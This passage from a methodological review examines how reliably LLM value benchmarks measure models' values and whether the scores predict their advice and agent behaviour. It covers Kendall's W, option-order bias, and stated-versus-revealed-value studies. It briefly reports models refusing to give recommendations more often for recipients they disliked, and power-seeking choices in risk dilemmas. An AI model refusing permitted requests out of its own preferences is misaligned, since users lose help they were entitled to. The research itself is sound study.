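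Each of these scores is an average over 10 to 29 items and 15 runs, so it contains at least 150 answers. Random ups and downs largely cancel out in such an average. The correlation between two averages of $k$ items is

$$r_k = \frac{r + (k-1)c}{1 + (k-1)c}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between two answers to the same item and $c$ is the average correlation between answers to different items. If the $k$ answers are reruns of a single item, $c$ equals $r$. With the 0.550 that Plisiecki and colleagues found, averages of 15 reruns would correlate at 0.95.

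Averaging over different items works less simply. If the items have nothing in common, $c$ is zero and the correlation stays at 0.550 however many items we add, because averaging removes the real differences between models as fast as it removes the noise. With 35 items, an average correlation between items of only 0.13 is enough to raise it to about 0.915. (This assumes that the three repeated items are typical of the 35, which is uncertain.)

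If averages correlate highly, the items must share something, but this could be a model's habit of agreeing with every statement rather than the value the designer meant to measure. Plisiecki and colleagues found that one common dimension accounts for 47.1% of the differences between models' scores on the 45 questionnaires, although these cover subjects as different as anxiety, religion and conspiracy theories. They link this dimension partly to how readily a model claims to have experiences and partly to giving socially desirable answers. If so, making a questionnaire longer mostly makes it measure that dimension more precisely.

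The percentage of exact matches can also mislead. On an anxiety item with four options, many models probably deny the symptom both times. Their answers match, but this does little to show that the item can distinguish between models. This may be why 70.5% of the answers matched while the correlation was only 0.550.

Researchers should therefore report consistency for whichever result they interpret. The consistency of averages is the right figure for a model's overall score, but anyone who quotes a model's answer to a single question, as newspapers often do, needs the consistency of single answers.

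### Levels, ranks and Kendall's W

As the example of the five paraphrases showed, models' scores can change while their ranks stay the same. Stable ranks are enough to choose the model with the highest freedom share, but a rule that no model may exceed a freedom share of 0.75 requires stable scores.

Kendall's W measures how well several rankings agree. In this invented example, four models are ranked in three roles:

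| Model | Advising | Acting | Judging | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

If the rankings agree, the sums are far apart, and if they contradict each other, the sums are similar. With $m$ rankings of $n$ models and no ties,

$$W = \frac{12S}{m^2(n^3 - n)}$$

where $S$ is the sum of the squared differences between the sums of ranks and their average. Here the average is 7.5 and $S$ is 35, so $W$ is 420/540, or 0.78. Identical rankings would give 1.

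Random rankings don't give 0, however. Their expected $W$ is $1/m$, which is 0.25 for four rankings and 0.50 for two. A $W$ of 0.51 is therefore some evidence of agreement between four roles but practically none between two languages. Converting $W$ to the average rank correlation between pairs of rankings makes the two cases comparable:

$$\bar\rho = \frac{mW - 1}{m - 1}$$

In the example, this gives (3 × 0.78 − 1)/2, or 0.67. For random rankings, it is 0 on average, however many rankings there are.

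### How stable GYROval's rankings are

Didenko and colleagues ranked their models separately within each of the four roles and seven themes, in both languages and at both temperatures. The language and temperature comparisons include only the eleven models that answered under both conditions.

| What varies | Axis | W | Chance value of W | Average rank correlation | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
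| Role | Obedient–emancipative | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Role | Sacred–secular | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| Theme | Obedient–emancipative | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Theme | Sacred–secular | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Language | Obedient–emancipative | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Language | Sacred–secular | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Temperature | Obedient–emancipative | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
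| Temperature | Sacred–secular | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

To see what chance would produce, the researchers generated 20,000 sets of random rankings for each comparison. All eight values of $W$ were higher than 95% of the values from the random rankings.

The ceiling in the last column is the correlation that perfectly stable models would reach. It is below 1 for roles and themes because each role has its own 28 items per axis and each theme its own 16, and even a model whose values never change scores somewhat differently on different items. Didenko and colleagues estimated this effect by moving items between the roles or themes 800 times and recalculating the correlation. The ceiling is 1 for language and temperature because the items are the same in both conditions and the answers hardly vary between runs.

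Only the correlation between themes on the sacred–secular axis is consistent with complete stability. It is low, at 0.41, but with 16 items per theme it couldn't be much higher. Between roles on the same axis, the correlation is 0.35 against a ceiling of 0.56, so the role itself, or the stories written for it, changes the order of the models.

"Better than chance" is a low standard for an audit. An auditor who ranks models by how secular their advice is, and then uses one as an agent, would be relying on a correlation of about 0.35. The ranking by emancipative values is much more useful. The ranking across languages is better still, and far more stable than the Political Compass rankings that Levy Yeyati and colleagues found in English, Spanish and French. In their own earlier work, from 2025, Didenko and colleagues had found that changing the language often mattered more than changing the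 model. They attribute the improvement mainly to using scenarios instead of short attitude questions, but they also changed the value framework and most of the models.

Models at the ends of the ranking changed rank least between roles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second on both axes in all four roles, while GPT-5 and Sonar Pro stayed in the lowest quarter on the obedient–emancipative axis. Among the models in the middle, T-lite, a small Russian model, ranked 19th out of 20 in one role and 4th in another. On the sacred–secular axis, gpt-oss-120b went from 4th to 18th.

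These moves occur because roles affect some models more than others. GigaChat 2 Max's emancipative share differed by 0.46 between its highest and lowest roles, and DeepSeek V3.2's by 0.07. Part of this contrast is noise, because each role's share comes from only 28 items. A model with a share of 0.65 and no sensitivity to roles would still typically show a difference of about 0.18 between its highest and lowest roles. It is therefore too early to call DeepSeek exceptionally steady, especially since its secular share differed by 0.36.

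Even for the panel as a whole, the levels varied considerably across roles and themes. The average share on the counted pole ranged from 0.55 for science items to 0.76 for family items, and the gap between acting and judging, as noted earlier, was over 0.2. Didenko and colleagues conclude that nobody should quote a score without reporting the mix of roles and themes behind it, which seems right.

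Ranks also look more stable when the models differ more. Didenko and colleagues discuss a study by Trhlik and colleagues, who measured the emotions and personality traits in texts by nine models in five contexts. The average $W$ was 0.66, close to GYROval's values for roles, but Trhlik and colleagues concluded the rankings were not stable. Their models typically differed by only 0.3 percentage points, so a tiny change could swap two models' ranks. GYROval's models range from 0.55 to 0.84. Adding a few extreme models to a panel would raise $W$ without making the benchmark better at separating the models in between.

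Didenko and colleagues also repeated the test with reasoning switched on. Five models gave the same answer with and without reasoning on 90% to 97% of the items. Most models in the panel changed fewer than 1% of their answers when they simply answered again, so reasoning probably does affect some choices. Didenko and colleagues did not calculate $W$ for this condition, and they used only one prompt template, so none of these figures measures the effect of paraphrasing the prompt. They cite a study of other benchmarks in which $W$ was below 0.55 on 10 of 25 tasks when the prompt template changed.

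### Stable ranks without values

GYROval's stable rankings could in principle arise even if the models had no values. The options appeared in a fixed order in the main run, and the counted pole is usually the second option. If two models ignored the content, and one picked the second option 60% of the time and the other 80%, they would score about 0.58 and 0.75 on the items whose poles are known. Apart from random variation, the second model would rank higher in every role and theme, in both languages and at any temperature, and $W$ would be high throughout.

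The published figures can't rule out that something like this contributes to the ranking. For each role, the twenty models' average score for secular and emancipative values is within 0.006 of the average share of second options they picked.

The content also affects the answers. Sonar Pro picked the second option in 35% of its answers when it acted for someone and in 68% when it judged someone, although the options were in the same positions in both cases. A preference for position alone can't produce that difference. But a model that responds to the content can still favour one position, and repeating the measurement in a fixed order doesn't remove that bias.

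Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored as the most secular and emancipative model, picked the second option in 79% to 88% of its answers, depending on the role. Mazeika and colleagues had found that an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tended to default to B when it had to choose. The newer model may have the same tendency, or it may hold the views its score suggests. It is impossible to tell which, because the options were presented in only one order.

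Didenko and colleagues tried both orders of the answer options in a pilot study and found no substantial effect. But they have no record of how many items and models the pilot included or how large the effects were, so it can't rule out a moderate bias in some of the models. They plan to repeat part of the benchmark in both orders. Asking all twenty models the 224 items once in reverse order would take 4,480 answers, about 3% of the 148,500 collected in English. If the ranking stays the same, that would be much better evidence for it than the 29 extra runs per item.

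### How reliability limits validity

Reliability can't establish validity, but it does limit it. If a score contains a lot of random error, it can't correlate strongly with anything, even with the very thing it measures. Let $r_{xx}$ be the reliability of the score and $r_{yy}$ the reliability of the outcome that researchers compare it with, such as ratings of a model's behaviour. If their errors are independent, the observed correlation is

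$$r_{xy} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation they would have without any error. Since $r_{\text{true}}$ can't exceed 1, the highest correlation that researchers can expect is $\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}$. A score with a reliability of 0.80 and an outcome with a reliability of 0.50 can correlate at 0.63 at most.

Didenko and colleagues don't give a reliability for GYROval's full scores, but their ceilings allow a rough estimate. On the sacred–secular axis, perfectly stable models would have an average correlation of 0.56 between roles. Putting four groups of items with that correlation into the formula for Cronbach's alpha gives a reliability of 0.84 for the whole axis. Using the seven themes instead, with a ceiling of 0.44, also gives 0.84. For the obedient–emancipative axis, both calculations give 0.94.

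The full sacred–secular score could thus correlate at up to 0.92 with a perfectly measured outcome. The limit falls to 0.75 for a score from a single role and to 0.66 for a score from a single theme. An auditor who tests only the items about work therefore considerably lowers the highest correlation the score could have with any outcome. Every stable difference between models counts as signal in these estimates, so a stable preference for the second option would also raise them.

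The outcome is often the less reliable of the two. Contreras compared his trait scores with ratings by 151 people, who read samples of the models' open-ended answers. He split each model's ratings into random halves to estimate their reliability, which ranged from 0.31 to 0.62 by trait. For guardedness, the self-descriptions had a reliability of 0.975 and the ratings 0.62, so the limit on their correlation is $\sqrt{0.975 \times 0.62}$, or 0.78. Across the five traits, this limit ranges from 0.55 to 0.78.

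Collecting more ratings would raise these limits, but running the questionnaire more times would hardly change them, since its scores are already almost perfectly repeatable. The actual correlations averaged 0.09, far below the limits, so random error in the ratings can't be the main reason why the models' descriptions of themselves failed to match what people saw.

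## Whether the scores predict other answers and conduct

Suppose a model picks freedom over security in 65% of a benchmark's items, and this figure hardly changes with the wording or the order of the options. An auditor would still want to know whether it predicts the model's other answers and conduct. If the son of the 70-year-old woman describes her falls without offering two options, does the model favour her staying in her own flat? If he lets the model arrange her care, does it look for ways to keep her there? Researchers have tested such predictions on tasks that vary in how much they resemble the original questions, and most of the clear successes are on similar tasks.

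### How values relate to one another

People who care a lot about power tend to care about achievement too, and less about benevolence. If a model's ratings followed this pattern, knowing one of its values would help predict the others. Rozen and colleagues gave their Schwartz questionnaire to six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, 300 times with each of five prompts. For each prompt, they correlated the 19 refined values across the 300 runs and mapped them, placing values that rise and fall together close to each other. They then rotated the map to fit one based on 53,472 people and added up the squared distances between each value's two positions, so a total of 0 would mean identical maps.

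With plain instructions, the total was between 0.42 and 0.92. It fell to between 0.10 and 0.23 when the prompt told the model to answer as a person who holds one particular value, such as obeying all rules and laws.

The poor result with plain instructions doesn't show that the models' values contradict one another. Runs of the same prompt hardly differ, so the correlations between them mostly describe random variation, as in the Q-sort study. The good result is also easier to achieve than it looks. Rozen and colleagues found that models gave the named value the highest rating and gave other values lower ratings the further away they were on Schwartz's circle, roughly in the shape of a cosine wave. Suppose value $i$ sits at angle $\theta_i$ and gets a rating proportional to $\cos(\theta_i - \theta_a)$ when the prompt names the value at angle $\theta_a$. If the prompts cover the circle evenly,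 the correlation between two values across all the prompts is

$$r_{ij} = \cos(\theta_i - \theta_j)$$

Neighbouring values then correlate strongly, and opposite values correlate at −1, as the theory predicts. The model can produce this pattern just from having learned which values people tend to combine, without preferring any of them.

Some models reproduced the pattern even when the prompt didn't mention values. At a temperature of 0.7, Gemma 2 9B had a total of 0.16 when it answered as a person of a given age, gender, occupation and hobby, and 0.12 when the prompt gave only a title and surname. Most of the other models did clearly worse with these prompts than with prompts that named a value. All of these results concern people the model imitates. With plain instructions, GPT-4 ranked following rules first among the 19 values and caring for those close to them 18th, while people ranked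 them 16th and first, respectively. These are old models, and newer ones may differ.

A model can also match people's average answers without matching how their answers to different questions correlate. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) gave 143 World Values Survey questions to four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. He correlated the answers to every pair of questions, first across a model's runs and then across human respondents, and measured the distance between the two tables of correlations.

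A Mistral model that reasoned before answering came closest to the American averages. Its mean squared difference from them was 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1, about as large as the differences between Western countries. But the distance between its table of correlations and the American one was 1.62, compared with 0.64 to 0.95 between human populations. Its answers were also much more strongly correlated with one another than people's were, as if each run followed a single attitude.

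Two features of the method may exaggerate the strength of these correlations. Each run was one long conversation, so the model's earlier answers were part of its input and could make later answers more consistent with them. And if there are only a few dozen runs, as Libovický recommends, many correlations will be large by chance. These features can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3 was tested under the same conditions and its correlations were about as strong as people's. Its table of correlations was still 1.29 away from the American table, because the questions whose answers were correlated were different from those for people.

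### Ratings, choices and free answers

STONIC is the largest test of whether a model's answers in one format predict its answers in another. Chetvergov and colleagues gave each of the 5,144 situations to the 35 configurations, 15 of them without instruction training, in three formats. The models rated each prewritten response separately, chose between pairs of the same responses shown in both orders, and wrote a short answer without seeing the prewritten ones. Later, each model chose between its own answer and the prewritten responses.

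To test whether ratings predict choices, the researchers gave each pair of responses 1 point if the model chose the one it had rated higher, 0 if it chose the other, and 0.5 if the ratings were tied. They subtracted 0.5 from the average so that guessing would score zero. Only 17 configurations gave enough usable answers for an estimate. All 17 scored above zero in each of the four sources, with a median of 0.228.

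Ten of the 17 also passed all the researchers' preset checks, such as the minimum share of usable answers from each source. The other seven had positive estimates too, so failing a check does not mean that their ratings failed to predict choices. The score of 0.228 may also understate the effect. If ratings were tied in 40% of the pairs, this score would mean that the model chose the higher-rated response in 88% of the rest.

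Whole value profiles were less consistent across formats. Chetvergov and colleagues ranked the ten Schwartz values by how strongly each model favoured them in each format. The median correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.50 between choices and free answers, and 0.43 between ratings and free answers. For a single model, a correlation of at least 0.43 in either direction between two rankings of ten values would occur by chance about one time in five.

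The 0.73 is probably too high, because the ratings and choices concern the same prewritten responses. If the scoring program mislabels a response, the error enters both profiles, and if the responses often mention benevolence, both profiles will tend to contain a lot of it. A stricter test compared a model's ratings with its free answer to the same situation and with its free answers to other situations. The profiles were more similar for the same situation in all 18 configurations that could be tested, but only by a median of 0.07 on a scale where 1 means identical. The researchers treat these results as exploratory because none of the profile comparisons met their own rule on coverage.

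In one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice. When it compared responses in pairs, a different response won all eight of its comparisons. The model's own answer was mainly about legal options and safety. Averaging these three results would produce a profile that matches none of them.

The models were much more consistent when one of the options was their own earlier answer. On a scale from −1 (always the prewritten response) to +1 (always their own), where 0 meant that the choice changed with the order of the options, the median was 0.79. All 17 eligible configurations preferred their own answers. This shows continuity in behaviour but is limited evidence about values, because a model may select for its own phrasing, or for a full answer that is more helpful than a terse option from MoralChoice. Models often preferred their own answer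 even when its value profile differed from that of their ratings.

Option order affected choices in all 18 configurations that qualified for this test. Ten leaned towards A and eight away from it, by up to 16 percentage points.

### Stated and revealed values

A model's stated values are those it ranks highest when asked directly, and its revealed values are those its choices in concrete situations favour. Chiu and colleagues compared the two using a set of dilemmas called AIRiskDilemmas. To measure stated values, they gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet pairs drawn from 16 values and asked which mattered more, with no neutral option. They then ranked the same 16 values by how often the models chose the actions linked to them in the dilemmas, which gave the revealed values.

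The correlation between the ranking of values from direct questions and the ranking from the model's choices was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked directly but first in their choices. Adding definitions of the values to the direct questions hardly changed the answers, so the models had probably not misunderstood the words.

With only 16 values, the margin of error is wide: the correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.4 for GPT-4o and from about −0.7 to 0.2 for Claude. We therefore can't say that the models choose the opposite of what they state, but strong agreement is unlikely.

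Chiu and colleagues also found that revealed values were more consistent than stated ones. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.762 for Claude's revealed ranking and 0.550 for its stated one. For GPT-4o, the figures were 0.692 and 0.629. But the two alphas measure different things, because the stated one compares five wordings of an abstract question and the revealed one compares five contexts, such as health care and education. The ranking in each context also rests on many dilemmas, whose peculiarities partly cancel out.

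A revealed ranking can also be consistent because the model avoids risk. Many of the dilemmas offer a risky action and a safe one. If a model always took the safe action regardless of values, values that usually appear on the safe side would win most of their contests, and values that often appear on the risky side would lose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which labelled the actions, often attached creativity to risky ones. Power seeking was 2.89 times as likely in choices linked to creativity as in other choices. All the flagship models ranked privacy first or second and put creativity, adaptability and learning near the bottom. They may value privacy highly or simply avoid risks.

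The format of the stated questions also matters. Mahajan and colleagues repeated the comparison with 24 models. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between stated and revealed rankings was about 0.2 when the model had to take sides in both the stated questions and the dilemmas. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could give a neutral answer to the stated questions and the researchers ranked the values by its remaining answers. Correlations generally rose across the models. When models could give neutral answers in the dilemmas too, many correlations dropped to zero or below.

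The rise makes sense if forced answers rank values arbitrarily when the model has no general preference between them, because leaving those answers out then removes noise. In the dilemmas, so many answers were neutral that too few choices remained to support a ranking. A low correlation is therefore partly a result of the protocol, and an auditor could reach a preferred conclusion about a model's honesty by choosing where to allow "it depends".

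Mahajan and colleagues then put each model's stated ranking into its instructions before it answered the dilemmas. This should have closed the gap if it existed only because models overlook their stated values. A few small models improved slightly, but many models, including all the Claude models, moved further from their stated rankings. Perhaps the instructions were too weak to change the choices, or perhaps the models followed them but linked the actions to different values from those in the labels. Asking the models which value each action served would help to decide between these explanations.

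Revealed values predicted behaviour outside the dilemmas to some extent. Chiu and colleagues compared the value rankings of 28 models with the models' published scores on HarmBench, which tests whether models help with harmful requests such as cybercrime. Models that ranked privacy, truthfulness or respect higher tended to be safer (correlations of 0.40 to 0.51), and models that ranked care, learning or sustainability higher tended to be less safe (−0.48 to −0.55). Six of the 16 values had significant correlations, far more than chance would normally produce, but only the one for sustainability would remain significant after a strict correction for 16 tests.

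General caution could explain these correlations, since a cautious model avoids the risky action in a dilemma and refuses harmful requests. The ranking might still be useful as an early warning, but it wouldn't follow that making a model care less would make it safer.

### Questionnaires and everyday behaviour

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that stays close to what chatbots do. Eight open models filled in a 40-item and a 21-item Schwartz questionnaire. The researchers also calculated how likely each model was to write the answers in Value Portrait, which human raters had linked to values, and ranked the values by the probability of their linked answers.

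The rankings from the two questionnaires agreed well, with an average correlation of 0.74, but they correlated with the ranking from the probabilities at only 0.31 and 0.28. For the 40-item questionnaire, the correlation with the probability ranking ranged from −0.08 for the smaller Qwen 3 model to 0.72 for Qwen 2.5 72B.

Part of the gap comes from the measurements. The shorter questionnaire is an abridged form of the longer one, so they should agree. The labels in Value Portrait also contain many chance correlations, as an earlier section showed, which lowers the reliability of any ranking based on them. If that reliability were 0.5, and we take the questionnaire's reliability as 0.74, even a perfect relationship would produce an observed correlation of about 0.6. An observed 0.31 would then correspond to a true correlation of about 0.5.

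Another explanation from Song and colleagues is that questionnaire items make it obvious what they measure. When the researchers reworded the items to make this less obvious, the models answered items about the same value less consistently. Telling a model to answer as a person of a certain background shifted its questionnaire scores in the way that real groups differ, but had no such effect on the probabilities of its everyday answers.

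The models might also do badly because psychologists wrote the questionnaires for people. Contreras tried to rule this out with his items about the habits of language models, but their correlations with human ratings averaged only 0.09. The highest was 0.40, for verbosity, and even its interval includes zero. The result for guardedness is more troubling because observers agreed most about that trait, yet the models' self-descriptions correlated with the observers' ratings at −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it as slightly more guarded than average.

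With 25 models, each correlation has a margin of error of roughly ±0.4, so a moderate relationship for any one trait remains possible. The average correlation across the five traits is more precise, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18. When Contreras compared direct statements with short scenarios about the same tendency, the models' rankings on the two were unrelated.

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, studied behaviour with more serious consequences. They gave 17 models established tests of sexism, racism and morality. Then they had the models write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighbourhoods to users who differed only in race, and advise on moral dilemmas. The test scores related to one another as theory predicts, with sexism and racism scores positively correlated. But none of the scores matched the corresponding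 behaviour, and for sexism and racism some of the correlations between scores and behaviour were negative.

The tests may still be right about what the models endorse. Jung and colleagues detected sexism in the letters by counting words that carry gender stereotypes, and a model can reject a sexist statement while repeating word patterns from the letters it was trained on. For an employer, though, only the letters matter. With 17 models, a correlation must also reach about 0.48 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so the study could easily have missed a weak positive relationship.

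*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' preferences from standard one-off questions with the preferences that best explained their moves in strategic economic games. Every model gave a high weight to environmental outcomes in the one-off questions. In the games, this weight was much lower, and the models also put less weight on their partner's payoff. This is what we would expect if direct questions draw out respectable answers, but the games also required models to anticipate another player, and a model that did this badly could look selfish.

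### Advice, refusals and effort

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest positive results. Five frontier models compared 72 possible donation recipients, choosing one from each of the 2,556 pairs. In separate conversations, the models advised a user on which of two recipients to support. The rankings from the models' choices and from their advice correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. When the models divided $100,000 among 36 of the recipients, their allocations still correlated with their preferences at 0.80 to 0.91.

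This is an easy prediction, since "which do you prefer?" and "which should I support?" are similar questions. The prompt also acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences. Refusals are a more demanding test. Slama and colleagues counted how often they had to repeat a request before a model gave a recommendation. All five models refused more often when they liked the recipients less (correlations of 0.57 to 0.83), though nothing in the prompt asked them to. However, a model may have learned to avoid controversial organisations, which would both lower its stated preference for them and make it refuse more often.

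Preferences were much worse at predicting how well the models performed tasks. Slama and colleagues told the models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the recipient, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no relationship. Preferences had no effect on performance in complex tasks with tools.

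Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, examined effort more closely. They fitted utilities to seven models' choices between outcomes, using the method from the study of GPT-4o and human lives. The outcomes were policies or lives saved, for people of different religions or nationalities and for different animal species. The utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices the researchers had held back.

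The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations for an imaginary competition. If a text won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model ranked either high or low. Three other models compared the two texts in both orders without knowing which outcome went with which. To check that the method could detect differences in quality at all, Zhou and Ackerman also varied other parts of the prompt:

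| Comparison | How often the judges preferred the first text | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against a dispreferred one | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Appeal to make an effort against no appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The preferred outcome did not clearly improve the work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the appeal to make an effort did in 25. The models therefore had room to improve, and the judges could detect improvement. This is strong evidence that fitted utilities can accurately predict a model's answers within a choice test without motivating the model.

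The last row shows that models don't ignore consequences altogether, since they wrote worse texts when winning would fund something harmful. Most of the outcomes in the main test were good, such as saving lives in one country or another, and a conscientious human writer would presumably work equally hard for either. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports, by contrast, that how long models persisted in its agentic task depended on who would receive the donation. Outcomes may affect persistence differently from quality, or the recipients may have differed more sharply than Zhou and Ackerman's outcomes.

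An interim note on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, reports mixed results for conversations. Its author, Tim, ranked 3,302 values for each model using a public set of 43,960 chat questions, each of which sets two values against each other. The rankings correctly predicted 88.1% of new comparisons for Grok-4 but only 62.4% for o4-mini, compared with 50% for guessing. Each value appears in only about 27 questions on average, which must make many of the ranks imprecise.

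Tim then had an automated auditor hold longer conversations with the four models whose rankings looked promising. The rankings predicted which value would prevail better than chance, and were more accurate when the two values were further apart in the ranking. For example, the rankings imply that Grok-4 would favour "dramatic craft" over "narrative restraint" more than 99% of the time, and GPT-4.1-mini about 85% of the time. The test covered only 20 pairs, chosen because the rankings predicted large differences. Rephrasing borderline requests to appeal to a model's favourite values generally didn't make it less likely to refuse. Tim suspects that training has given models firm rules about refusals that override their other priorities.

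### The same conflict as an agent's task

A model that arranges the woman's care for her son has to read files, make bookings and perhaps ask questions, instead of picking an option. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,335 tasks of this kind in 394 simulated software environments. Each task contains a conflict between two values that the instructions don't mention. Psychologists checked every task and its two reference solutions, one for each value. A language model then scored what the agent did at each important step.

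Dong and colleagues gave four models the same items both as multiple-choice questions and as agent tasks, and the two formats produced very different value profiles. They also prove formally that the two profiles can differ, but the proof adds little because it amounts to the fact that two distributions are the same only if every average over them is the same.

The change of format probably has several effects. A multiple-choice item states the conflict, whereas an agent has to notice it. Suppose the son asks the model to book a place in the residence, and a note in his mother's file says she wants to stay at home. A model that books the place may put security first, or it may never have opened the file. Telling the agent about the note in half of the runs would distinguish overlooking the note from deciding to override it. The scoring also changes, from a single letter to a judge's rating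 of many steps.

The software around the model, called a harness, also shifted the results. Dong and colleagues tested 14 models and four harnesses, including Codex and Claude Code, and found that a harness's effect depended on the model. Written instructions for particular skills changed the agents' values even more. A score for the model alone therefore can't describe every product built on it.

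The agents' profiles were, however, surprisingly similar across models. In one set of everyday values, privacy came last or second to last for all 14 models, although flagship models had ranked it first or second in AIRiskDilemmas. The two benchmarks use different definitions and competing values, so these results don't directly contradict each other, but they make it hard to defend a general claim that current models put privacy first.

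### How much a failed prediction counts

People also act against the values they profess, so a gap between scores and behaviour doesn't by itself disqualify a test. But psychologists have evidence that people's scores have some predictive value. Song and colleagues, for example, found that people's questionnaire profiles helped to predict which Value Portrait answers they identified with, even for participants whom the researchers had left out when linking answers to values. Interpreting models' scores requires separate evidence, which is mostly missing for Contreras's questionnaire.

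A better defence of the scores is that behavioural tests also have format effects, so a low correlation between a questionnaire and an agent task can result from the format of either one. Researchers can check this by measuring the behaviour in two ways. Contreras used human raters and a panel of language models, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.51 on average. In his results, the choice of judge affected whether a scale appeared to predict behaviour. Self-descriptions of responsiveness, roughly how well a model adapts to the user, correlated at 0.53 with the language models' ratings but at only 0.18 with the human ratings.

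A score may also be valid for one use but not another. The pairwise preferences that Slama and colleagues measured predict models' donation advice well but predict the accuracy of the same models' work poorly. This fits the general finding that asking people about a specific action predicts that action better than measuring a broad trait does. A benchmark about care for elderly parents might predict a model's advice to the woman's son quite well without predicting its views on free speech.

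Even successful predictions should be compared with a simple baseline, because models often agree with one another. If 12 of 14 models recommend the residence, someone who predicts "residence" every time is right for 86% of them without looking at any scores. A value score is informative about a particular model only if it helps to identify the two exceptions. Slama and colleagues' rankings could be tested in a similar way. If a model's preferences predicted other models' donation advice almost as well as its own, the rankings would mainly reflect what current models have in common.
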